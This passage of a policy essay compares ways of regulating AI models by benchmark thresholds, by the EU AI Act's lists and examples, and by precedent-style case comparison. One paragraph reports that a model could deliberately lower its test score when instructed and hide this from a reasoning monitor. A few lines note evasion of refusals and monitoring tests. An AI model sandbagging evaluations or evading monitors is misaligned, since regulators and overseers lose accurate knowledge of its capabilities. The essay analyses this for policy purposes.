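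They then asked 18 models every question six times. The five best models gave the right answer on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts. To measure reliability, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on that measure. Small differences between models also became larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts (91.2 against 97.8 percent) but 29.4 points behind on reliability (63.0 against 92.4). Part of that gap comes from Opus refusing some harmless questions, which the researchers counted as failures. Because they chose questions that models get wrong, the figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

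A law's choice between these figures should depend on the harm. Somebody who wants a working cyberattack can keep trying. If a model succeeds one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. ExploitBench reflects this by giving full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes full control. A clinic that uses a model to read charts needs it to be right every time, so the lower figure matters more there, and a single pass mark would not suit both uses.

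### Changing the score without changing the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reported two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best score was 62.7 percent with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with a set-up that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves. Five weeks before, OpenAI had described a similar effect on an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

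OpenAI had a strong incentive to look for the better set-up, because a high score is good advertising. A company trying to stay below a legal threshold of 70 percent could run only the ordinary set-up and report 62.7 percent without breaking any rule about honest testing. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

A model can also score below a threshold by refusing to answer. In the table above, Astra's score on tacit knowledge is 63 percent if refusals count as failures and 90 percent if they count as successes. Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge largely in place, and users sometimes get around refusals with cleverly worded requests. OpenAI deliberately counts refusals in the model's favor, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions. A law based on test scores would have to choose how to count refusals.

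Questions and answers also leak, as they did when Astra recalled an old browser flaw. A test's software can also contain clues. OpenAI retired a test of protein binding partly because some versions of the model had worked out from a software label containing "single_true" that each question had exactly one right answer.

The concern with FrontierMath was that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the details. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The evidence does not suggest that this helped its models much, since five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

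A model could also do badly on purpose if it recognized a test. OpenAI found that Astra could lower its score on a test of dangerous knowledge when instructed to, and that a monitor reading its reasoning rarely noticed if the instructions also told it to hide this. OpenAI did not find Astra lowering its score unprompted. But if the law required models to score below a threshold, developers would have another reason to prefer a model that underperforms, whether or not they knew why it did.

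### Renewed tests, run by outsiders

Most of these faults are weaker if a regulator uses several tests, replaces them regularly and has outsiders run them. It is harder to do badly on ten tests without anyone noticing than on one. New questions can't have leaked into old training data, and outsiders have no reason to choose the weaker set-up. Some testers already do parts of this. Kelly and colleagues at Google published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. SecureBio tested Astra before release with the filters that protect ordinary users switched off, and also tested a version trained not to refuse.

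Epoch AI also uses questions that have no known answer to leak. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. By September, Astra had solved two.

Good tests are expensive, though. One run of ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $48,000 at most of Astra's settings. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to time its tasks, so a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month off to do it. For biology, OpenAI needed unpublished laboratory data from outside scientists, and it consulted 14 experts before choosing thresholds that it still calls preliminary. If tests last one to three years, a regulator would have to pay for much of this repeatedly.

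Outside testers also need enough time with the model. The UK AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, but had too little time to finish the tests in which the model acts as an agent. It also said that leaked questions might have inflated one of its results. Longer testing would delay the release of models that turn out to be harmless.

Renewing the tests and keeping them secret also makes it harder for developers to predict whether they will cross the threshold. A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, but it cannot practise on secret questions or know which tests will apply when training ends. A regulator can publish the capability it is worried about and a few sample questions, and keep the rest secret, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath. Developers would then know roughly what the law covers, but not whether it covers them until they have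 the test results.

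## The lists and examples of the EU AI Act

A model can be tested only after it is built, and its capabilities may have little to do with how people use it. For most AI systems, the AI Act relies on lists instead of test scores. A system is high-risk, and so subject to the Act's strictest duties short of a ban, if it belongs to a listed kind of product or has a listed purpose. The Act also requires the European Commission to publish examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, so it combines lists with exemplars.

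### Regulated products and listed uses

Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. A camera system that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but a program that predicts which floor the lift should wait at is not. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this route and a second one, for systems with listed uses.

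Legislators narrowed the product route in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They thought the Act's definition of "safety component" was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk. A system used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer qualifies as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. A product that needs outside assessment only because it might interfere with radio signals no longer falls under the product route.

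They also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products in Section B. Instead, sector regulators write matching requirements into their own rules, and the Commission has to do this for machinery by August 2028. Because of this move, most high-risk duties no longer apply directly to an industrial robot's vision system, for example.

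Annex III covers systems by purpose. It has eight areas, each with specific uses:

- biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance from their faces
- critical infrastructure, such as safety components in the water supply
- education, such as grading exams
- employment, such as filtering job applications
- essential services, such as scoring people's creditworthiness
- law enforcement, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence
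- migration and border control, such as helping to examine visa applications
- justice and democratic processes, such as assisting judges

An AI system is not high-risk just because it operates in a listed area. A university chatbot that answers questions about admission requirements operates in education, but answering such questions isn't a listed use, so the chatbot is not high-risk.

### A hiring tool from start to finish

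Suppose a company sells software that compares job applications with the job description and the records of successful past employees, scores each applicant, and shows the recruiter the ten who score highest.

The company first has to ask whether the program is an AI system. It learned its scoring from past records, so it "infers" in the sense of the Act's definition. The company then has to check whether the Act bans the program. The Act forbids emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and in February 2025 the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices extended this to recruitment. A program that judged applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in video interviews would be illegal, but this one reads only text. Annex I doesn't apply because the program is not part of a regulated product.

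Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, and mentions filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Whether a system is covered depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider (here the software company) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission considers a use to be on the list even if the recruiter is free to overrule every score, because human involvement does not change what a system is for. California's privacy rules, by contrast, exempt a loan-scoring spreadsheet if an employee reviews its scores properly.

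Article 6(3) offers the company one more way out. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 made every system with a listed use high-risk, and legislators added an exception for systems that do not materially influence decisions. A system qualifies if it is intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates
- improve the result of work that a human has already finished, such as the wording of a written evaluation
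- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human's assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files

The hiring program does none of these. The Commission does not count scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a recommendation about a particular person as mere preparation.

Even if the program met one of the conditions, the exception would not apply, because the program profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. A system with a listed use that profiles people is always high-risk. The company could try splitting the program into separate modules that extract data, match it and display the result. The Commission would assess the modules together if their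 joint output influences a decision, and it applies the same principle to groups of AI agents.

The company must therefore manage the program's risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and make human oversight possible. These duties begin on 2 December 2027. But if the program is on the EU market before the cut-off date, the company can keep selling it without meeting these duties until it significantly changes the design. That gives companies a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

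### The company classifies itself

The company answers all these questions itself, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that its program is not high-risk. As a safeguard, the Act requires a company that relies on Article 6(3) to write down its reasons before selling the system and to register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. National market surveillance authorities can also ask for the assessment, order corrections and fine a company that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Self-classification does save officials work. If they had to approve every classification in advance, they would spend much of their time on programs that schedule interviews.

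The database has a serious gap because it includes systems that have a listed use but qualify for the exception, and omits those whose providers decide they have no listed use at all. Under the Commission's draft, a program that emails applicants to confirm receipt of their applications, using the right name and pronouns, has a listed use and is exempt, so its provider must document and register it. A program that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker has no listed use, so its provider has to do neither. A provider with a doubtful case therefore has good reason to argue that its program has no listed use instead of claiming the exception.

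### ChatGPT and the list of uses

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by intended purpose. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the Council and the European Parliament were still working on the text. A chatbot that writes poems, summarizes contracts and ranks CVs has no single purpose by which to classify it. Governments in the Council had begun discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, but Parliament's position of June 2023 put duties on the underlying models, and the final Act has a separate chapter on them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as now regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

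The list of uses still helped, since ranking job applicants is a listed use whether a specialized program or a chatbot does it. But a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model needs information that only the model's developer has, and the list gave that developer no duties. The list also could not cover dangers that exist before anyone has chosen a use. A model that is good at writing cyberattacks is dangerous whatever its developer intended, and no entry in Annex III describes it.

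The Act therefore puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on developers of systemic-risk models. Annex XIII lists the criteria by which the Commission can give a model below the compute threshold that status:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or estimates based on the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
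- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives these criteria no weights and does not specify how many a model must meet, so it works more like a standard than like Annex III, which names uses. This lets the Commission designate a small model that is strong because its developer distilled it from a better one. The Commission can also consider how many people a fault would affect, which compute does not measure. But a developer whose model is below the compute threshold cannot reliably predict whether the Commission will designate it.

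The list of uses still applies to products built on these models, and the European Commission's draft partly closes the gap for them. Under the draft, if a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for everything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. Terms of service that forbid screening job applicants do not exclude that use if the advertising shows people doing it.

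A customer who changes a chatbot's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is less clear who has those duties when a recruiter pastes two hundred CVs into a chat window and asks for the best ten, because the employer is using the chatbot for a listed purpose but has not changed the software. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this division of responsibility.

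With the Omnibus, legislators also banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system intended to produce such material. They also may not sell a system without reasonable safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. The provider of a general image generator therefore cannot avoid these bans just by declaring a harmless purpose.

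### Adding a use to Annex III

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III by delegated act, the same procedure as for the compute thresholds. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the systems already on the list.

The comparison of risks turns the existing entries into exemplars. An official who wants to add a new use must show that it is as dangerous as an existing entry, such as credit scoring. Article 7 also names features to consider, such as how much people depend on the outcome, whether they can reverse it, and whether the user of the system has power over them. The official therefore has more guidance than Hart's boy, who saw his father take off his hat but did not know which details mattered.

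The restriction to eight areas is much less flexible. An AI companion that lonely teenagers confide in does not obviously belong to any of them. Even if such companions proved very dangerous, the Commission could not add them by delegated act, and the legislature would have to amend the Act.

Critics say lists are slow to update, but the Commission must review Annex III every year, and it can also remove uses or change the conditions in Article 6(3). The legislature can sometimes move quickly too. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it, with the new bans included, on 8 July 2026. They hurried because the high-risk duties were about to apply, and an amendment about AI companions would have no such deadline.

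### Four pairs of examples

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with a "comprehensive list of practical examples" of high-risk and other systems. Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* quotes the provision. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. The part on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages, but the Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change. For each use it describes systems that have the use, systems that do not, and systems that have it but qualify for the exception. Many of the examples form pairs:

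| High-risk | Not high-risk | What separates them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program writes a job description and decides which qualifications to require | A program writes a job description from qualifications that a recruiter chose | Who sets the criteria |
| A program searches online profiles for a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | A program organizes CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Whether the program narrows the field |
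| A program ranks candidates for a recruiter | A program ranks vacancies for a candidate | Who controls the program and sees the result |
| A border gate compares a traveller's face with the passport and a criminal database | A border gate compares a traveller's face with the passport only | Whether it searches for an identity or confirms one |

The Commission's reason in the job-description example is that the required qualifications strongly influence who gets the job, and a program that derives them from past hiring may repeat old discrimination. By the same reasoning, a program that drafts interview questions should be exempt if the recruiter decides what the interview will test, and high-risk if the program does. A program that suggests ten qualifications from which the recruiter picks six is an intermediate case. It is probably high-risk, because elsewhere in the draft the Commission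 treats specific recommendations as an influence on decisions.

The Commission's reasons for treating the CV database and the sourcing tool differently are much weaker. According to the draft, the database has no "material impact" on selection, while the sourcing tool "directly and meaningfully" affects it. This restates the legal test without explaining how the programs differ. Recruiters choose the criteria in both cases, and a recruiter who searches the database for welders with five years' experience also gets a shortlist. Perhaps the sourcing tool judges whether a loosely written profile meets the criteria, while the database finds only what a CV states. But the Commission does not say this, and a modern search tool that ranks CVs by meaning would do both. The Commission also calls the database a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. A company could not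 safely rely on this pair to classify a new system.

The two matching programs do nearly the same computation, so the technique does not determine whether a program is high-risk. The Commission explains the difference by noting that the candidate, not the employer, starts and controls one of the programs, and that only the candidate sees its results. Who sees the results also separates several examples about existing employees. A program that compares a salesperson's results with the company average is not high-risk if only the salesperson sees the comparison.

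A commercial job site would be harder to classify. Candidates use it to find vacancies, as in the example of the candidate's program, but employers may pay to appear on it, as they do for targeted job advertisements. The Commission classes those advertisements as high-risk because they affect who hears about a vacancy, and a site's ranking does that too.

The border gates are excluded because the Act leaves out systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A camera at a power plant that compares each arriving person with a database of everyone allowed to enter is not a remote identification system either. This example shows that the distinction is not whether a face is compared with one stored image or with many, as the first two examples alone might suggest. The important feature seems to be whether the person takes part in the identification. The worker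 presents a face to get in, while the traveller presents one for the passport check but not for the police search. A long list of examples is useful because each one can rule out a wrong generalization from the others.

It can also create conflicts. The Commission says that a system that assigns pupils to schools by home address, siblings and the places available profiles them, so the exception cannot apply. But it exempts a program that averages a pupil's marks into a final grade because this is a narrow procedural task, and it doesn't discuss profiling there. A final grade seems to evaluate a pupil more than an address does. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI also exclude basic data processing, so a program that only calculates a weighted average may not be AI.

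The criticism that the examples lack reasons is therefore only partly fair. Most examples come with an explanation, but when the explanation is only that a system does or does not "materially influence" a decision, readers learn how that system is classified and little about how to classify others.

### Examples of banned practices

The Commission published its guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. They also use pairs of examples. A call centre that tracks its employees' anger from their voices breaks the ban on emotion recognition at work, but one that tracks its customers' anger does not, although its system will usually be high-risk. Because the ban mentions the workplace, a reader can see the reason for the difference and easily extend the pair to a shop whose cameras track the emotions of its staff or its shoppers.

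Also under both sets of guidelines, inferring emotions from the way somebody types uses biometric data, but inferring them from the words does not. This distinction is easy to apply but hard to justify by the ban's purpose, because an employer might learn more from an employee's messages than from their keystroke rhythm. A program that infers emotions from the words could still be high-risk if the employer uses it to monitor employees' behaviour.

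These examples are easier to extend than the ones on hiring because the bans depend on facts such as where a system operates and what data it uses, while Article 6(3) depends on the degree to which a system influences a decision.

### What an example is worth in law

Like the guidelines on the definition of AI, both sets are non-binding, so a company that relies on an example could still lose in court. The examples will still matter in practice because national market surveillance authorities are expected to follow the guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

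The examples in the Commission's guidelines may matter most where the Commission enforces the Act itself. Under the Omnibus, its AI Office supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a price-fixing cartel, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its published guidelines in an individual case without good reasons, because it has to treat companies equally. A chatbot developer under investigation by the AI Office could make the same argument if the final guidelines contained an example close to its product.

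The examples still aren't precedents. No company argued that the CV database should be high-risk or that the sourcing tool should not be, and no authority had to rule on either question. The Commission made up short descriptions that leave out most of the facts a dispute would raise, such as whether the database ranks its search results.

### Late guidelines and later deadlines

The duties for systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for products under Annex I a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and guidance were late, and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

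The late guidelines were only part of the cause. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The Commission proposed the Omnibus that November, more than two months before its own guidelines were due. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the missing guidelines then played a key role in speeding up the law's passage, and that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act guidance delay raises compliance uncertainty* reports that industry groups wanted enforcement to wait for final guidance and standards, while some lawmakers objected to repeated delays.

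Industry's complaint was reasonable. A company cannot sensibly redesign a product for rules that may not apply to it, and examples were due under the Act six months before the duties began. But the status of many systems was never in doubt. The company with the hiring program could have worked out from Annex III and the rule on profiling that its program was high-risk, and applicants will now wait sixteen months longer for the protection.

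The Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and promised final guidelines by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The guidelines had not appeared by early December. The standards bodies published one of the missing standards, on quality management, in October and are still developing the rest. If the Commission keeps its promise, companies will have about eleven months between the final examples and the first high-risk duties, compared with six under the original timetable.

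## How a decided case settles the next one

Unlike the examples in the European Commission's guidelines, a precedent binds courts. When an English or American court settles a disputed point of law, lower courts must decide later cases with the same relevant facts in the same way, and most appeal courts must also follow their own earlier decisions. Courts in both countries developed much of the law on contracts and accidents through such decisions, without a statute. A regulator could classify AI models in a similar way, by ruling on a few and comparing each new model with those.

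### Following, distinguishing and overruling

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a judgment into five parts: the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling that answers the question, and the result, meaning who won. In its example, a trustee, who looks after property for another person's benefit, wrongly gives the property to someone who paid nothing for it and didn't know anything was wrong. The beneficiary sues, and the court orders the recipient to return the property. It rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying for it, must give it back.

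Now suppose that another innocent recipient has already used such a gift as security for a loan. The ruling covers this person too, so the next court has three choices:

- It can follow the precedent and order the recipient to return the property.
- It can distinguish the precedent, ruling that recipients who have relied on the gift to their cost may keep it.
- It can overrule the precedent, declaring that the first court was wrong.

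Any court may distinguish an earlier decision by finding a difference that takes the new case outside it, but only some courts may overrule one. The English Court of Appeal, for example, cannot overrule a decision of the country's highest court. Overruling normally changes the law for the past as well as the future.

A court that distinguishes an earlier case must keep all the conditions of the old ruling and add at least one more, and the new ruling must still produce the old result on the old facts. The court can't rely on a fact that was already true of the first case. The first recipient acted in good faith and lost, so a later court can't let someone keep trust property just for acting in good faith.

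It is less obvious why a court should follow a decision it thinks was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds the usual arguments weaker than they look. Fairness between the parties doesn't require a court to repeat a mistake. People do expect courts to follow precedents, but mainly because courts already do so, so the expectation can't justify the practice. Predictability is a better reason, because judges disagree, and people would find it hard to plan if each judge decided every question afresh. Predictability is also the main benefit that precedents about AI models would offer a company and that the Commission's non-binding examples don't.

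### From the mail coach to the ginger beer

The American lawyer Edward Levi showed in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949) how far a line can move when courts draw it case by case. His example begins with *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case of 1842. Wright had contracted with the Postmaster General to provide a mail coach and keep it in repair. The coach broke down and lamed its driver, Winterbottom, who worked for somebody else. The court would not let Winterbottom sue Wright because the two had no contract.

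Courts then made an exception for dangerous things. In 1852 New York's highest court held a drug maker liable for selling belladonna, a poison, in a jar labelled as dandelion extract, although the patient's family had bought the jar from a pharmacist. In the English case of an exploding lamp a year earlier, a judge had contrasted dangerous articles with a machine "not in its nature dangerous", and gave a carriage as an example. For the next sixty years, courts sorted products by whether they were "inherently" or "imminently" dangerous:

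| Year | Court | Product | Supplier liable without a contract? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1842 | England | mail coach | no |
| 1851 | England | oil lamp | no |
| 1852 | New York | poison labelled as medicine | yes |
| 1869 | England | hair wash | yes |
| 1870 | New York | wheel of a circular saw | no |
| 1873 | New York | steam boiler | no |
| 1882 | New York | painters' scaffold | yes |
| 1908 | New York | bottle of aerated water | yes |
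| 1909 | New York | coffee urn | yes |
| 1912 | England | soldering lamp | no |

It is hard to find a meaning of "inherently dangerous" that covers a bottle of aerated water but not a steam boiler. A lawyer in 1910 could only ask which earlier products a new one resembled.

That year Donald MacPherson bought a new Buick from a dealer in upstate New York. As Goldberg and Zipursky recount, a year later a wheel with a hidden defect crumbled, the car left the road and MacPherson was seriously hurt. Buick relied mainly on *Winterbottom* and on New York decisions that also limited whom a manufacturer could owe a duty. It had good reason to be hopeful, because in 1915 a federal appeals court in New York held that Cadillac owed nothing to a driver who had crashed when a wheel made of rotten wood broke.

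MacPherson won in 1916. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the exception for dangerous things was not limited to poisons and explosives. If a product is reasonably certain to endanger life when made carelessly, it is "a thing of danger", and a manufacturer that knows people other than the buyer will use it must make it carefully. He distinguished the steam boiler case because the buyer had tested the boiler and the maker had known that its own test would not be the last. He also wrote that precedents "from the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern travel.

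After that the category excluded very little, since almost any product that can hurt people is dangerous when badly made. England reached a similar result in 1932, in the case of a woman who said she had found a decomposing snail in her ginger beer. The House of Lords ruled that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care if her story was true. In 1946 the highest court of Massachusetts wrote that *MacPherson* had caused "the exception to swallow" the general rule. Levi saw this as the last phase of a cycle in which courts build up a concept, apply it fairly steadily for a while, and then find that it has broken down.

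The courts did keep the line up to date this way without any legislature having to act, and most lawyers today would say they ended with a better rule than they started with. But it took 74 years to get from the mail coach case to *MacPherson*, and the year before that decision, even a very good lawyer could not have told a car maker whether it would be liable to someone injured in a defective car bought from a dealer.

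The ginger beer case also shows why it can be hard to say what a precedent has settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the bottle was a beverage, but also a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that could cause injury if made carelessly. Depending on which description a later court picks, the decision covers a few drinks makers or most of industry. Judgments rarely give an official wording of their ruling, so the later court has to work it out from the reasoning as a whole.

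### Comparing cases dimension by dimension

In the 1980s the computer scientists Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley wrote HYPO, a program that argued about American trade secret law. It described each case by its "dimensions", which are features that favour one side more strongly as they increase. One dimension was the number of outsiders a company had told its secret, and a higher number helped the defendant accused of stealing it. According to *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022), however, 10 of HYPO's 13 dimensions were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the parties had signed a confidentiality agreement.

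HYPO produced the arguments that two good lawyers might exchange, without picking a winner. One side could cite any precedent that had gone its way, if the new case was at least as strong for that side on at least one dimension. The other side could reply by pointing to a dimension on which the precedent had been stronger for the first side, or by citing a precedent with the opposite result.

Later researchers wanted to know when precedents leave a court no choice. Horty (2025), a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has developed a logical theory of this, and Prakken (2021) sets out several versions of it in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*. The simplest is the result model, which considers only the facts and the outcome of each precedent:

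a court must decide new case F for side s if there is a precedent P, decided for s, such that on every dimension d, F(d) favours s at least as much as P(d) does

Suppose a regulator scores AI models from 1 to 5 on how long they can work unsupervised, how good they are at hacking, and how easily people can get access to them. A higher score is always more reason to regulate. The regulator has decided two cases, A and B, and now has three new models to decide on.

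| Model | Working time | Hacking skill | Ease of access | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 5 | 2 | precedent: regulated |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | precedent: left alone |
| C | 4 | 5 | 3 | must be regulated, since it is at least as high as A on everything |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 | must be left alone, since it is no higher than B on anything |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3 | open |

E is a worse hacker than A, but it is a better hacker than B and works for longer, so the decisions on A and B don't settle E's case. The regulator has to decide E on its merits, and that decision becomes a precedent. If the regulator regulates E, it must also regulate a model scoring (5,4,3), and if it leaves E alone, it must also leave alone a model scoring (3,3,2).

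There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible sets of scores. Precedent A settles 12 of them and B settles 16, which leaves 97 open. Regulating E would settle nine more, and leaving it unregulated would settle 24. Two or three decisions therefore leave most sets of scores open, and how many each decision settles depends on where in the range it falls.

The method's big advantage over a combined score like the Epoch Capabilities Index is that officials don't have to decide how much hacking skill counts against ease of access. Even if they disagree about that, they can agree on C, because C is at least as worrying as A however they weigh the scores. The scores don't need to measure real quantities either, as long as a 4 means more than a 3.

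This advantage shrinks as dimensions are added. If scores were independent and never tied, a new model would have one chance in eight of beating a given precedent on all three dimensions, but one in 1,024 of beating it on all ten. The real odds would be higher, because a model that is better at one kind of task is usually better at others. But ease of access doesn't follow skill, since a company can sell a very strong model to a handful of customers or give a weak one to everybody.

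A higher score on each dimension also has to count consistently for or against regulation. Ease of access may not meet this condition, because a model that anyone can download is easier to misuse but also easier for outside researchers to examine. Somebody also has to assign the scores. If a company can persuade the regulator that C's hacking skill is 4 instead of 5, C is no longer settled, and all the difficulties of test scores come back.

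### Adding the court's reasons

Under the result model, what a court wrote doesn't matter. This makes precedents very easy to distinguish, because a later court can point to any dimension on which the new case is even slightly weaker. Under Horty's "reason model", the reasons the court thought were enough to justify its decision also matter.

Prakken illustrates it with trade secrets. In one precedent the plaintiff won. Two things counted in its favour: the defendant had obtained the secret by deceiving it, and it had taken security measures. Two things counted against it: the information was available elsewhere, and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. Suppose the court ruled that the deception alone was enough. Then it has ranked the reasons:

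{available elsewhere, disclosed} < {deception}

In a new case the defendant also used deception, but the plaintiff had no security measures. Under the result model, a court could distinguish the precedent because the plaintiff's case is weaker. Under the reason model, it could do so only if the defendant had some further point in its favour, since the first court had already decided that deception outweighed the other two.

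The same idea works with scores. Suppose that when the regulator regulated A, at (3,5,2), it explained that (2,4,2) would have been enough. It must then regulate E, at (3,4,3), without another decision. The precedent settles 32 of the 125 combinations, compared with 12 if the regulator had given no explanation, so explaining decisions gives companies much more guidance than only announcing them.

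The regulator's explanations have to be consistent with each other. If it had also explained that it would have left B alone even with scores of (3,4,5), its two explanations would lead to opposite decisions on E. Prakken therefore adds the condition that a court may not choose a rule that makes the body of cases inconsistent.

Horty found in 2019 that the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model when features come in degrees. Suppose the regulator's explanation for A was "a hacking skill of 4 is enough". It could still leave E alone, giving as its reason that E's hacking skill is *only* 4. That reason wasn't present in A, which scored 5, so the earlier decision didn't rank anything above it, and the regulator's explanation for A doesn't constrain its decision on E.

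Horty suggested two repairs. One is to forbid a court to depart from an earlier rule on the dimension that the rule is about. The regulator would then need a reason based on working time or access to depart from the rule, and E is at least as high as A on both, so it would have to regulate E. The other is to accept only rules that use certain salient values, such as round numbers. Prakken's own solution is to make the court give a sufficient value for every dimension, as with (2,4,2) above. This can express less than the original model, but Prakken thinks it is easier to use. That seems right for a regulator, because an official could write "2, 4 and 2 would have been enough" in a decision and a company could check it.

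### Does a comparison need a rule?

The formal models assume that everyone already knows which features of a case matter, but many legal scholars doubt that people can learn this by comparing cases. For example, whether a knife is more like a gun or a teaspoon depends on whether the subject is weapons or cutlery.

Alexander, in *Bad Beginnings* (1996), calls analogical reasoning in law a fantasy. On this view, a precedent binds a later court only to the extent that it laid down a rule. Under a speed limit of 55, a Toyota at 65 is "like" an Acura at 65 and unlike a Honda at 50, but without the limit there would be no reason to group the cars that way. Alexander and the legal scholar Emily Sherwin developed this view in later joint books, arguing that if no rule covers the new case, the judge is making a fresh moral judgment, whatever cases the opinion cites.

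Cass Sunstein, whom Alexander criticizes, thinks that comparing cases can produce the general principle. *Analogical Reasoning* (2021) describes five steps: one case has certain features, a new case shares some of them, the law treats the first case in a certain way, some principle explains why, and that principle covers the new case too. Sunstein admits that finding the principle is the hard part, but argues that people who disagree about justice in general can often agree on a modest principle for the case at hand. Alexander summarizes this view using English decisions on lost property. The finder of banknotes on a shop floor may keep them, but gold rings at the bottom of a pool belong to the landowner. People with different political theories might agree that a brooch found in the window frame of a requisitioned house is more like the banknotes than the rings.

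Brewer (1996), in *Exemplary Reasoning*, describes the process in more detail. A judge who is unsure about a new case proposes a rule that would sort the old ones, then checks whether there are good reasons for the rule. If the rule, the reasons and the old cases don't fit together, the judge adjusts them until they do, and only then applies the rule. *MacPherson* fits this account well. Cardozo's rule about things that are dangerous when badly made accounted for the scaffold and urn cases, but he had to explain away the boiler case.

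Brewer treats distinguishing as the same process in reverse and illustrates it with *Mills v. Wyman*, an 1825 American case. A father had promised to repay a stranger who had nursed his sick adult son. Courts enforced some promises to pay debts that creditors could no longer collect by law, but the father had never owed the stranger anything.

Alexander objects that, on Brewer's account, the rule alone decides the new case, so a judge who has the rule no longer needs the old cases. Brewer replies that finding and testing a rule is different from applying one, and that judges need the cases to find it.

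In the formal models, somebody has to choose the dimensions and their direction before anyone can compare two AI models, and those choices are general norms, as Alexander would expect. But Model C gets an answer without a rule for how the dimensions trade off, while Model E needs one. So Alexander is right that the 97 open combinations need such a rule, but wrong about the other 28.

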